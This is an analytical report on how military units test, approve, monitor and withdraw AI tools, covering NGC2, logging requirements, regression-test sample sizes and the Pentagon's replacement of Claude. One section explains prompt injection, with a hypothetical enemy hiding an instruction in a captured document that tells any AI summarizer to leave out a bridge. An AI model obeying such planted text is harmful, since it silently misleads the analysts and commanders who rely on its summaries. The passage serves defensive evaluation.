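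Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said four weeks after the memo that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. He told Stone that many of the fixes had taken days or weeks (*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, 2025). Officials said the September exercise had gone ahead "without delay" (dev.ua, *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*).

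Luckey's explanation is plausible and would account for the speed. A company can quickly switch on an existing logging feature, while repairing hundreds of faults in other companies' code usually takes longer. His explanation is also a warning to assessors, because a product's safety feature can be switched off in the copy a unit uses.

On balance, the check worked. An official with the power to withhold approval examined the prototype before the exercise and recorded its faults, and the company apparently fixed most of them. Prototypes are bound to have faults. The failure came earlier, when someone loaded outside applications before the Army had assessed them, so the reviewers had to examine software that was already installed.

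The Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, said that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business" and that officials should raise such concerns in conversation. Talking may be quicker, but it leaves no record for the next unit, and outsiders know about these faults only because one person wrote them down and another leaked the document. The Army doesn't seem to have held the memo against its author, Chiulli, since its web pages later listed him as acting chief information officer.

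The check also depended on NGC2 having an authorizing official, a large contract, and a vendor with engineers on call and a reputation to protect. Most user-adopted tools, such as a model that a sergeant downloads, lack these.

### What later tests found

By August 2026 the Army was scanning and reviewing every NGC2 application before letting it into the system, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army Cyber Command had assessed the system's defenses alongside the exercises for a year. During one test, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and quarantined it while investigators looked into it. Axios did not report whether anyone had compromised the application. Eleven months earlier, the memo had said that the Army could not see what users were doing.

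Security measures can make software harder to use, which can in turn weaken security. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles. Commanders got the vendors to change it so that soldiers log in once. Soldiers who can't log in under fire will share an account or leave a tablet unlocked, and the log will then record the wrong person. A unit should therefore repeat its trials with the security features switched on.

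There is much less public evidence on whether a skilled attacker could still get in. The Army's test command reported progress in every part of the system after an exercise in January and February 2026, but left a review of vulnerabilities to later events, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). The division's commander had promised to bring in "red teams", people who play the enemy, but he described them as looking for the division's radio signals (Breaking Defense's *What's next for Army's ambitious Next Gen C2 effort* (2025)). Looking for radio signals doesn't test whether an attacker could break into the software.

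In July 2026 about 10,000 soldiers used the system for ten days in the Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *Ready, but not done* (2026) reported that hardware overheated, connections failed fairly often and some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed. The U.S. Army declared the system "ready to scale" in *Army leaders* (2026). Neither account includes results from an attempt to break into the system, and no such results appear to be public. The Army may have good reasons to keep them secret, but a unit about to receive the system should ask to see them.

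More units are now getting NGC2. The III Armored Corps began receiving its radios and servers in September, and I Corps was due to get the whole system, starting with software in October (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). The official in charge acknowledged that these units will have less time to learn the system than the two divisions that tried it first (DefenseScoop, 2026, *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans*). In October the Army also awarded $93.6 million to nine companies for further applications, which means more outside code to assess (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

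### What consumer apps expose

Soldiers who use a consumer app on their own have no authorizing official to write a memo. Kreps points out that when Ukrainian troops coordinated over WhatsApp and Telegram, the apps leaked metadata despite their encryption. Metadata shows who sends messages to whom, when and from where. An enemy who can't read the messages may still notice that 30 phones in one farmhouse become busy before each attack. A captured phone exposes the messages too.

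On September 19, 2024, Ukraine's cybersecurity coordination center banned Telegram on the official devices of soldiers, officials and critical infrastructure workers. Kyrylo Budanov, the military intelligence chief, told the center's meeting that Russian special services could read users' personal messages, including deleted ones, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *The NCCC has decided to restrict the use of Telegram* (2024). Other agencies said Russia used the app to spread malware, locate users and adjust missile strikes. The council did not publish Budanov's evidence, but his claim is technically plausible because Telegram's ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted and the company holds the keys.

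According to UNN's *The ban on Telegram on official devices*, the ban exempted people who needed Telegram for their official duties and did not cover personal phones. A soldier could therefore obey the ban and still have the app on a personal phone. A wider ban would have been hard to enforce, because 44% of Ukrainians got news and information through Telegram, according to a 2023 poll cited by Kyiv Independent.

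A public chatbot can expose more than a messaging app does. A messaging app's metadata might show that a headquarters is busy, but an officer who asks a chatbot to tidy up an operations order has sent the plan itself to a company's servers. The officer may not know how long the company keeps the text, which employees can read it or whether the company will train a future model on it. Someone who can read the logs could also infer a plan from questions that look harmless on their own, such as one account asking about river depths, bridge weight limits and the weather on Thursday.

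### Instructions planted in documents

Network security doesn't address prompt injection, in which a passage in a document is worded like an instruction and changes what a language model does. An ordinary program keeps its instructions separate from its data, but a language model receives the builder's instructions, the user's question and any documents as one run of text. Developers train models to follow the builder and treat documents only as information, but nothing besides that training enforces the distinction, so prompt injection can sometimes succeed.

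Suppose an intelligence section uses an agent to summarize local news and captured papers. The enemy guesses this and adds an instruction to one document, in type too small for a person to notice, for any AI reading it to leave out a certain bridge. The summary reads well and does not mention the bridge. Nobody has stolen a password or exploited a fault in the code, and the log shows an authorized user opening a permitted document.

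The training organization SANS reports that prompt injection is again first in the latest list of language-model risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software weaknesses. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more power to act than its task requires, rose from sixth to third. A community vote determines 75% of the ranking and data on 7,714 incidents determines the rest, so the ranking mostly reflects what specialists worry about.

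Newer models resist planted instructions better, but a low failure rate is less reassuring when an enemy is trying to cause failures than when they happen by chance. If each planted instruction has a 1% chance of working and the enemy plants 300, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, assuming they succeed or fail independently. An enemy who can buy the same commercial model can also test instructions on it first and plant only the wording that works.

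Limiting what a successful instruction can do is safer. An agent that reads outside documents should not also be able to send messages, change files or open databases it doesn't need. A unit can test the tool by hiding a harmless instruction in some practice documents, such as one to end the summary with the word "pineapple", and counting how often the word appears. It can also ask whether the tool's security approval covered the model. The DoD CIO's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* sets out security priorities for the model as well as the infrastructure it runs on.

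### What a log has to contain

Kreps wants every AI-assisted recommendation to include the time, the model version, the confidence threshold and the supporting evidence. Investigators also need to know what the user did with the recommendation, as a hypothetical incident shows.

At 4:12 one morning, a decision-support system marks a vehicle in a farmyard as a rocket launcher. An officer approves a strike, and artillery hits the farmyard at 4:31. At dawn a patrol finds a burned-out grain truck.

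| Missing from the log | What investigators can't find out |
|---|---|
| Times of the recommendation, the approval and the strike | Whether a launcher had been there and left; whether the officer took 15 minutes to decide or 15 seconds |
| Model version | Whether last week's update caused the error; which other units are running the same version tonight |
| Inputs, with their dates | Whether the image was old; whether the truck really looked like a launcher; whether a document contained planted instructions |
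| Confidence score and the threshold in force | Whether the software had rated the match as doubtful; whether someone had lowered the threshold to get more targets |
| The user's action | Whether the officer opened the image, dismissed a warning or approved the strike without looking |

The log should also keep the output exactly as the officer saw it. A language model may answer the same question differently later, so investigators can't rely on asking it again. Chatbots often give no confidence score, and the log should record when there was none. A chatbot's statement that it is "90% sure" doesn't count as a score, because it is generated text and not a measurement.

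If the Army makes the 1,000 targeting decisions an hour it hopes for, saving a five-megabyte image with each one would take five gigabytes an hour, or 120 a day. That fits on an ordinary drive, but a weak radio link could not carry it, so a unit at the front would have to store its logs locally and send them later. The unit should encrypt them, because a captured log would show the enemy what it had seen and missed. Users should not be able to edit the log, and the contract should give the military access to any part that the vendor holds.

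Shadow use produces no such record. The best substitute is a copy of the question, the answer and the time that the user saves by hand, but people seldom do this when they are in a hurry or breaking a rule.

A unit can test whether its logs are good enough before anything goes wrong. It can pick one of the software's recommendations from last week at random and give an officer who was not on duty an hour to work out, from the log alone, what the software showed, what the recommendation was based on and who acted on it.

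## Setting limits, testing again after changes, and withdrawing a tool

Before anything goes wrong, somebody has to decide what people may use a tool for and when they must stop. Full approval or a complete ban works badly for a tool already in use, because approval covers uses nobody has tested and a ban takes away something people rely on, which some will quietly keep using. A limited approval lets people continue with the uses supported by evidence while the assessor tests the others.

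### What to write in the approval

Suppose a brigade's intelligence section has been using an image-recognition tool that marks vehicles in drone video. Its approval could be as short as this:

*The intelligence section may use version 3.2 to decide where to send reconnaissance drones, in daylight, without snow, over open farmland. An analyst must confirm each vehicle in the new video before reporting it. Nobody may use the tool to choose targets for a strike or to conclude that an area is empty. The brigade's operations officer, Major Lee, owns the risk. This approval ends on October 31. The section must stop using the tool if anyone changes the model or its alert threshold, if logging fails, or if the tool misses 10 or more of the brigade's own vehicles in a weekly sample of 50.*

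The permitted task is described as a specific decision, such as "where to send reconnaissance drones", because "intelligence support" could mean almost anything. The permitted conditions are those in which the tool was tested, so users can tell when they are working outside them.

The risk owner should be someone who can order people to stop using the tool and who will be held responsible for the harm if it stays in use. That rules out the vendor, and usually the soldier who built or found the tool. Officers change jobs every few years, so the approval should lapse when the owner leaves unless the successor has signed it.

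The expiry date depends on how soon the evidence will go out of date. October 31 makes sense here if snow usually arrives in November. For a drone that has to get past Russian jammers, a month might be too long. Expiry should normally stop people from starting new work with the tool, but not shut it down during an operation.

A rule for withdrawing a tool needs to specify a number or an event that a tired sergeant can recognize. A vague condition such as "if performance becomes unacceptable" leaves the decision to the people who most want to keep the tool.

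### Building a case from incomplete evidence

An assessor can justify these limits with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. The evidence for a tool that troops have adopted is nearly always incomplete, but the assessor can still make a sound argument by claiming less, as in this assurance case for the brigade's tool.

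| Claim | Evidence | What is missing | Limit that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool finds most vehicles in clear weather | It found 180 of the brigade's own 200 vehicles | Tests on enemy vehicles, which look different and hide better | Nobody may conclude that an unmarked area is empty |
| It works in other conditions | It found 6 of 20 vehicles in snow | A larger sample in snow; any test at night or in towns | Daylight, no snow, open farmland |
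| Its false alarms do little harm | It wrongly marked 2% of civilian vehicles on a busy road | Rates on other roads | Reconnaissance only |
| Analysts notice its mistakes | They caught 48 of 60 planted errors | Results from the end of a long shift | An analyst confirms each vehicle in new video |
| The tests describe the tool in use | The brigade ran them all on version 3.2 | Any test of version 3.3 | The approval ends when the model changes |

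Recall in clear weather is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. Where only one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, a tool with this recall and false-alarm rate raises about two false alerts for every correct one. That is tolerable for sending out reconnaissance drones but not for drawing up a target list, so the evidence supports using the same software only for the first.

The main weakness of an assurance case is that its writer usually wants the tool approved and can choose which evidence to include. Someone outside the section should look for flaws in the argument, such as a common situation that no row of the table covers. An empty "what is missing" column would be a reason to doubt the case.

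The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists assurance cases among its best practices, along with continuous testing and task-by-task certification. It covers systems that act physically in the world and excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", so most targeting software falls outside it. An assessor can still use assurance cases for that software.

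An assurance case may also be of little use outside the service that produced it. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, Courtney (2026) points out that each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force model that predicts engine failures, its testers would not even have to read the Air Force's case. Courtney accepts that different uses need different cases, and objects only to the lack of a common standard for the evidence. Until such a standard exists, an assessor should attach the test images and the method as well as the conclusions, so that the next unit can check them.

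### Four speeds of change

The last row of the table goes out of date fastest. A vendor may replace the model, a user may rewrite an agent's instructions, or an administrator may lower the alert threshold. The enemy may also change its camouflage while the software stays the same. A single test before fielding covers none of these changes, which can come quickly.

In Ukraine, updates to the Delta battlefield map reached units within days. The 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors worked on Maven in 90-day cycles. Hegseth's January 2026 order directs the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with vendors that their latest models can be deployed within 30 days of public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". But Courtney reports that security approvals in the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer. In the Army, approval for the office network doesn't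 cover a device in the field, which needs a separate assessment.

If a company releases a model every two months, it will have released one to three newer ones by the time a unit gets approval for the first. The Barrier Removal Board can waive some of the steps, but Courtney notes that the board deals with delays one at a time, after they arise.

The reasons for the updates also differ. Ukrainian developers hurry because the enemy has changed something, and Maven's cycles ended in exercises where soldiers could try the new version. The 30-day period starts when a company launches a product, even if no unit has a problem that the new model would solve. A newer model is usually better on average, and a unit stuck with a year-old one is at a disadvantage. But the order sets a deadline for making a model available, so a unit whose platform offers both versions can keep using the old one for a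 few weeks while it tests the new one.

### How many cases a regression test needs

Suppose a tool gave the right answer in 90% of cases before an update, and the unit wants to know whether the new version has fallen to 85%. That would mean 150 errors in every 1,000 cases instead of 100. If the unit tests each version on only 50 cases, the expected difference is two or three errors, which could easily be due to chance.

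The unit first has to choose how often it will accept being wrong. Testers commonly set the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. They often set the power, the chance of detecting a fall that is real, at 80%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, the number of independent cases needed for each version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

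The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. To detect a fall from 90% to 85%, n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680. If the fall occurs only in snow, the unit needs about 680 cases in snow.

With monthly updates, a unit that tests each new version on fresh cases needs 8,160 cases a year, on top of the first 680. If it takes five minutes to find a case and establish the right answer, those 8,160 cases take 680 hours, or a third of one person's working year. Comparing December's score with November's is also flawed, because the weather may have changed along with the software.

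Running both versions on the same cases avoids that flaw and needs fewer cases. Cases that both versions get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which is better. Only the share on which exactly one version is right, d, affects the number needed:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the new version fails on 7% of cases that the old one got right, and succeeds on 2% that the old one got wrong, d is 9% and the unit needs about 280 cases. The number needed depends on how similar the versions are. If their errors were unrelated, d would be 22% and the unit would need about 690 cases, so reusing the same cases would not reduce the number needed per version. A replacement from a different company may be closer to this situation than a minor update is.

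| Practice over twelve monthly updates | Cases to prepare | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 680 fresh cases for each new version | 8,160 | 680 |
| 280 fresh cases a month, run on both versions | 3,360 | 280 |
| 280 cases at the start, with 70 replaced each month | 1,050 | 88 |
| The same 280 cases all year | 280 | 23 |

The last option takes little work but is risky, because by December the images from January no longer resemble what the drones record, and a vendor who has seen the cases can tune the model to them. Replacing a quarter of the set each month is a reasonable compromise. The savings are smaller for a chatbot, because somebody has to read and mark every new answer even if the questions never change. Marking 280 answers a month at five minutes each takes 280 hours a year.

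A test of this size will usually miss a fall of one percentage point. Twelve updates that each lose a point would take the tool from 90% to 78%, so the unit should also compare each new version with the one it originally approved. Even if no update made any difference, twelve independent tests would have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one false alarm. A unit that gets a bad result should therefore keep using the old version and repeat the test with fresh cases before rejecting the new one.

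A brigade that receives updates every few days can't prepare hundreds of test cases for each one. But about 60 cases per version are enough to detect a fall from 90% to 70%, so the brigade could run those before installing an update and run the full test when it has time.

### Replacing Claude in fielded systems

In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace Anthropic's Claude in a great deal of fielded software at once. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, Anthropic refused, and in early March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions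 for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks. This was in the first week of the war with Iran, in which the Maven Smart System was reportedly running Claude.

Contractors had built Claude into their own products, so people had to find it before they could remove it. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to search their systems for Anthropic's products and remove them by September 1, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), relaying a Breaking Defense report. A list of which model each tool contains would make such a search much shorter.

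By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had moved "months ago". Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both".

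Users can judge speed and convenience well, but Michael didn't compare how often the models are wrong. He is also an interested party, since he wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation.

Some testing very probably took place. Anthropic gave the California court evidence that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model before its operational use, and the government did not rebut it. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with earlier baselines and with people's answers. The Pentagon presumably did something similar with the replacements. No results appear to be public, either for the models alone or for Maven as a whole with its users. Outsiders may not learn much more soon. President Trump ordered the Pentagon's AI office rebranded as the SIO, and *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered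 rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts want it to publish more about itself, as it did under its old name.

Testing the new model alone would not be enough. Developers word an agent's instructions to suit one model, and another model may respond to them differently or write map coordinates in a format that the next program can't use. Even two versions from one company can behave differently. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the commercial version refused some of the agency's prompts. A refusal is easier for users to notice than a summary that leaves out something the old model would have included.

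Michael's memo had warned that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. The California court found it undisputed that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. Changing it requires installing a new model. The federal appeals court in Washington replied, in effect, that the Pentagon will always need the next version, and that Anthropic's training shapes each one. It said the Pentagon can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). For a tester, the installed version is therefore a fixed baseline, and every upgrade is a new component that needs a regression test, whichever company made it.

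The two courts reached opposite results because they applied different laws. On August 27 the California court set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal. On September 25 the appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a broader 2018 law. The dissenting judge thought that law was meant for sabotage and deception, not for a supplier that openly enforces its terms. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, since it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

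The exclusion remains in force for now. Even if Anthropic wins, Claude may not return, because the California court accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. The Pentagon's case was based on trust and contract terms, not on Claude's error rate. A unit can therefore lose a tool that works well, and should plan for that possibility when it approves a tool.

Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it, and the Pentagon now uses several. Having several makes it easier to replace one but adds to the testing. If three companies each release six versions a year, a unit that wants all of them available for one tool would have to run 18 regression tests. If each test produces 280 answers and each answer takes five minutes to mark, the marking takes 420 hours a year.

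### Monitoring a tool and falling back

A regression test shows what an update changed, but to notice changes in the world, a unit has to keep checking the tool while people use it. The brigade's approval requires a weekly check on 50 of its own vehicles, and 10 or more misses trigger a stop. If recall is still 90%, this will happen by chance in only about one week in 40. If recall has fallen to 80%, the check will trigger a stop in 56% of weeks, with a 91% chance of doing so within three weeks. Three weeks is a long time in a war, and a larger sample would shorten the delay.

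Checking the tool against the brigade's own vehicles won't show that the enemy has started using a new kind of camouflage net. The unit can also track signs that don't require knowing the right answers, such as how many of its images show snow or darkness, how often the tool reports low confidence and how often analysts overrule it. Soldiers who switched off Maven algorithms when they saw accuracy fall were doing this kind of monitoring by eye. If analysts suddenly overrule the tool less often, it may have improved, or they may have stopped checking it.

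For systems that move or shoot, the Pentagon's guidebook also recommends runtime assurance, in which a simpler, well-tested program monitors the AI and takes over if the AI crosses a set limit, such as the edge of a permitted area. Such a limit is much harder to write for a summary of intelligence reports.

When a new version fails, the quickest fix is usually to go back to the old one. The unit can do this only if it has kept the old model with its instructions, settings and documents, and if the vendor still lets customers use it. The contract should guarantee that access for some months after each update. Someone should also practice switching back, because the old version may not be able to read files saved by the new one.

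The old version doesn't help if it has the same weakness in snow, if it has a security hole, or if the order is to remove every version, as with Claude. The unit then needs another tool or a way to do the work by hand. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief said the Maven Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. Closing those systems saves money but leaves less to fall back on. A headquarters could run one exercise a year with Maven switched off to find out what its staff can still do.

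### Why units keep tools that have been withdrawn

When a tool is withdrawn, people still have to do the work they used it for. In September, one official told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and did in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. The official didn't describe putting government data into it, and one person's estimate is weak evidence about everyone else. But a twelvefold difference would tempt many people to do the same.

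Commanders also looked for substitutes. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported in April that generals and combatant commanders were suddenly calling small AI companies. They had good reason to, but any product they found would have needed its own tests. Withdrawing one tool can therefore lead to the use of several untested ones.

Some copies of a withdrawn model survive by accident. A laptop that rarely connects to the network won't receive the order to delete the model, and an agent may keep using one its builder has forgotten about. Other copies survive because people decide the order wasn't meant for them, especially if it came without a reason. A specific reason, such as "it missed 14 of 20 vehicles in snow", is more persuasive than "no longer authorized".

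It helps to have a replacement ready before the withdrawal date and to let people export their work. Users of the Air Force's NIPRGPT could not export theirs. A month after the withdrawal, the risk owner can search the network logs for the old tool and ask its heaviest former users how they now do the same job. If they can't name an approved tool or describe a manual method, some of them are probably still using the old one.

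## Changing institutions so that testing keeps up with adoption

Hardly anyone requires or pays units to list their AI tools, test each update and keep a backup. Several proposals would change that, but they all face the objection that testing takes time troops don't have.

### The argument over speed

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy makes the objection that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people intend. Courtney notes that the strategy also orders a budget review for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. Planners therefore have a reason to include an AI tool even when the exercise wouldn't answer any question they have about it.

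The case for speed is strongest when the alternative to an untested tool is also dangerous. A Ukrainian brigade without guidance modules flies drones that usually miss, and Air Force planners working without AI produced a viable plan less than half the time. Each month of testing prolongs the use of those methods. Testers also can't foresee how an enemy will react to a tool, and by the time a long test ends, the vendor may have replaced the model. People who can't get an approved tool may turn to one that nobody has tested. Both Pentagon leaders and the Senate Appropriations Committee have complained about the slow pace. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists the "lagging pace" of buying innovative technology among the weaknesses that military operations in 2026 exposed.

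But the strategy's sentence compares the risk of delay with the risk of error without estimating either, and it can't be true of every tool. Waiting a month for better meeting notes does little harm, while a wrong entry on a target list can kill people within minutes. Troops lose most from delay and civilians near a target lose most from errors, so a commander who counts only friendly casualties will tend to find testing too slow. The law of war requires feasible precautions to protect those civilians, however much time a tool saves. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argue that even the bills now before Congress leave important gaps in that protection.

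Cutting tests may not save much time. GAO found in December 2025 that when programs blame delays on problems found in testing, the usual cause is an unrealistic plan, which the test exposes. Skipping the test won't help a program whose design doesn't work. In 2019, shortly before the Pentagon rewrote its acquisition policy to emphasize speed, major programs expected to take an average of 10 years to deliver a first capability. By June 2025 the average was about 12 years, though the two averages cover different sets of programs, so they don't prove that the new policy failed. For software, accepting another service's security approval could save months, much more than dropping a two-week test of the tool's answers.

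### When a test is worth its delay

Let p be the probability that a tool has a serious defect, d the share of such defects that a test catches, and C the cost of a defect that nobody catches. Let b be the tool's monthly benefit and t the length of the test in months. The test is worth its delay when:

p × d × C > b × t

Suppose a targeting aid would prevent 10 casualties a month by helping a unit find rocket launchers sooner, but has a 10% chance of containing a defect that would cause 300 casualties before anyone noticed. A two-month test would catch 80% of such defects. On average, the test would prevent 0.1 × 0.8 × 300 = 24 casualties, and the delay would allow 10 × 2 = 20. The test is narrowly worth running, but it would not be if the chance of a defect were below about 8%.

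Someone in a hurry might put that chance at 5% and a critic at 15%, and they would reach opposite conclusions. The best evidence for choosing between them would be how often testing has revealed serious faults in similar tools. The formula also compares averages, but a commander could reasonably worry more about a small chance of 300 casualties than about a steady loss of 10 a month.

The result changes if the unit can use the tool for some tasks before testing is finished. Suppose that the tool would prevent 10 casualties a month, 6 of them by helping the unit decide where to send reconnaissance drones, and that the defect would do no serious harm in that use. The unit can start using it for reconnaissance now while testing it for choosing targets. The delay then means 4 more casualties a month, or 8 in all, while the test still prevents 24.

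The next table adds a shorter test, which takes two weeks and catches half of the serious defects.

| Plan | Casualties prevented by the test | Casualties caused by the delay | Net gain over full use at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-month test, no use until it ends | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Two-week test, no use until it ends | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Two-month test, low-risk use starts now | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Two-week test, low-risk use starts now | 15 | 2 | 13 |

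If nobody may use the tool in the meantime, the short test is better, because the extra six weeks of testing prevent 9 more casualties but the delay causes 15. If low-risk use has already begun, the delay causes only 6 casualties, and the longer test becomes worthwhile. Letting people use a tool early, within limits, therefore makes proper testing easier to justify. This works only if people keep to the limits. If officers start choosing targets from the tool's output in the second week, the unit is taking the full risk while believing it has avoided it.

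A unit in heavy fighting uses an AI tool more, which raises both its benefit and the damage a defect can do, so war doesn't automatically justify putting speed ahead of testing. The case for testing first is clearer in peacetime, because waiting does almost no harm then, while an undetected defect would still be there on the first day of a war.

### Putting testers where people adopt tools

When units adopt tools themselves, usually nobody is responsible for starting a test. Assigning a tester to each brigade would give someone that responsibility. The tester would keep a list of the tools, test them and tell a commander when an approval no longer fits how people use a tool. If each tool is updated monthly and someone must mark 280 answers per update, one full-time tester could keep up with about seven chatbot-based tools.

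A hundred such testers would be more than twice the 45 civilian posts that the operational test office had in September 2025. They would also need training and somewhere to work. A House proposal might help with workspace by creating a central list of test facilities, including those of universities and companies, and allowing regional test hubs, according to the House Armed Services Committee.

The military has partly tried this idea, including through continuous testing during Maven's development. Courtney cites the Navy's Task Force 59, which began testing commercial unmanned boats in 2021 with software for spotting unusual activity at sea. It deliberately bypassed normal acquisition and greatly shortened the time between a sailor's complaint and an engineer's response. He gives no figures for the software's accuracy, and fast feedback can improve a tool without anyone measuring how often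 it is wrong.

A tester who works for the commander who wants the tool has the same conflict of interest that Congress tried to remove in 1983. If the service's test command wrote the tester's performance evaluations and received a copy of every result, the tester still wouldn't be fully independent, but the commander would find it harder to hide a bad result.

GAO's December 2025 report addresses a related problem, which is that testers often join a program late. GAO identified four practices at leading companies, which involve testers from the start of product planning, test in short repeated cycles, and collect feedback from users throughout. They also use digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a product, and digital threads, which link the records of its design and tests. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent needs included some of these practices, but its policies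 for major programs and the middle tier, where most of the weapons money goes, largely did not.

GAO made 13 recommendations for writing these practices into the policies of the Pentagon and the services. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. Changing a policy costs little, but a digital twin is expensive. Government testers also need a contract that lets them use the manufacturer's model. A twin's quality depends on what its builders include, as DARPA found when its simulated F-16s had no rule against overloading the airframe.

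Maven's 90-day cycles already followed much of this advice. A tool that a staff officer builds alone lacks the first practice, involving a tester from the start. The Pentagon is also cutting test oversight while GAO asks it to improve testing. Hegseth ordered the cuts in November 2025, when he also ordered the department to modernize its test facilities. GAO had already finished its draft, so it didn't assess how that order would affect its recommendations.

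### Sharing what one unit has learned

A catalogue of vetted tools would spare the next unit from starting its testing from scratch. The Pentagon has the beginnings of one in the Tradewinds marketplace and in NGA's accreditation program. Entries are easy to publish but hard to keep accurate, because someone has to repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model. An outdated entry may be worse than none, because people tend to question a tool less when they believe someone has tested it, as the West Point cadets did. Each entry should therefore give the version, task, conditions and date of the test, and be removed when the version changes.

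A sandbox is a separate computing environment where people can try a model without touching live networks, before they use it for real work. Without one, a staff officer may first try a new agent on the day's real work. The Army kept its CamoGPT chatbot partly for a similar purpose, testing agents. The main difficulty is getting realistic data. A sandbox full of tidy, invented reports will make an agent look better than it is, much as a training range with few civilian vehicles does for a target detector.

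Courtney's most ambitious proposal is a joint certification that every service would accept, with three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots, document summaries, administrative automation | Automated security scans and performance benchmarks within 72 hours |
| 2 | Intelligence aids, supply planning, maintenance predictions | A 15-day review that builds on the first service's certification |
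| 3 | Autonomous weapons, targeting, combat systems | A full assurance case, judged by a joint authority |

The first two tiers would fit within the 30 days that the January strategy allows for deploying new models. If a full test takes 400 hours, five services that each run their own would need 2,000 hours. With joint certification, one full test and four 60-hour reviews would take 640 hours. Joint certification would also prevent disputes like the one between the Air Force and the Army over NIPRGPT.

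Some of the skipped testing would have been useful, though. If one full test misses 20% of serious defects, two would together miss only 4%, provided that their misses are unrelated. A light review is unlikely to catch as much as a second full test, so a fault that the first service overlooked could reach all five.

Courtney's tiers are also based on the type of product, although the risk depends on how the tool is used. An agent that summarizes routine reports would get its certificate in 72 hours and could keep it after the operations section started giving it patrol reports. Certifying each tool for a named use would be safer.

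Another weakness is that Courtney would have the head of the Pentagon's AI office chair the certification board, though that office is also under orders to deploy new models quickly. Courtney worries more that the board will be slow, and suggests returning its authority to the services if it misses its own deadlines during the first 18 months. That would give the board a strong reason to approve tools quickly, with no matching penalty for approving a bad one. An added rule could suspend the board's power to certify a type of tool after a serious failure that its tests should have caught.

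Nobody has tried this pathway. Courtney expects the services to resist, especially the Navy's testers, and acknowledges that he has no cost estimates.

He also proposes a bill of materials for AI, a file that would accompany each model from one service to another. It would contain the model and data cards, the model's training history, any third-party models inside it, the other software it needs, the results of simulated attacks and the government's rights to use each part. The file would help with searches like the one for Claude. It could also catch legal problems, because some free models have licenses that forbid commercial or government use, and a sergeant downloading one may not notice.

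Companies already produce bills of materials for ordinary software. According to the statement that accompanied the 2026 defense act, the same policies should cover AI "where feasible". Vendors would do most of the work, and some will refuse to reveal how they trained a model. An agent that a staff officer builds would need only a much shorter file with the model version, the instructions, the documents and a list of what the agent can open or change. The host platform could generate that file automatically. Testers can use a bill of materials to see what is in a tool and what to test, but it is not evidence that the tool works.

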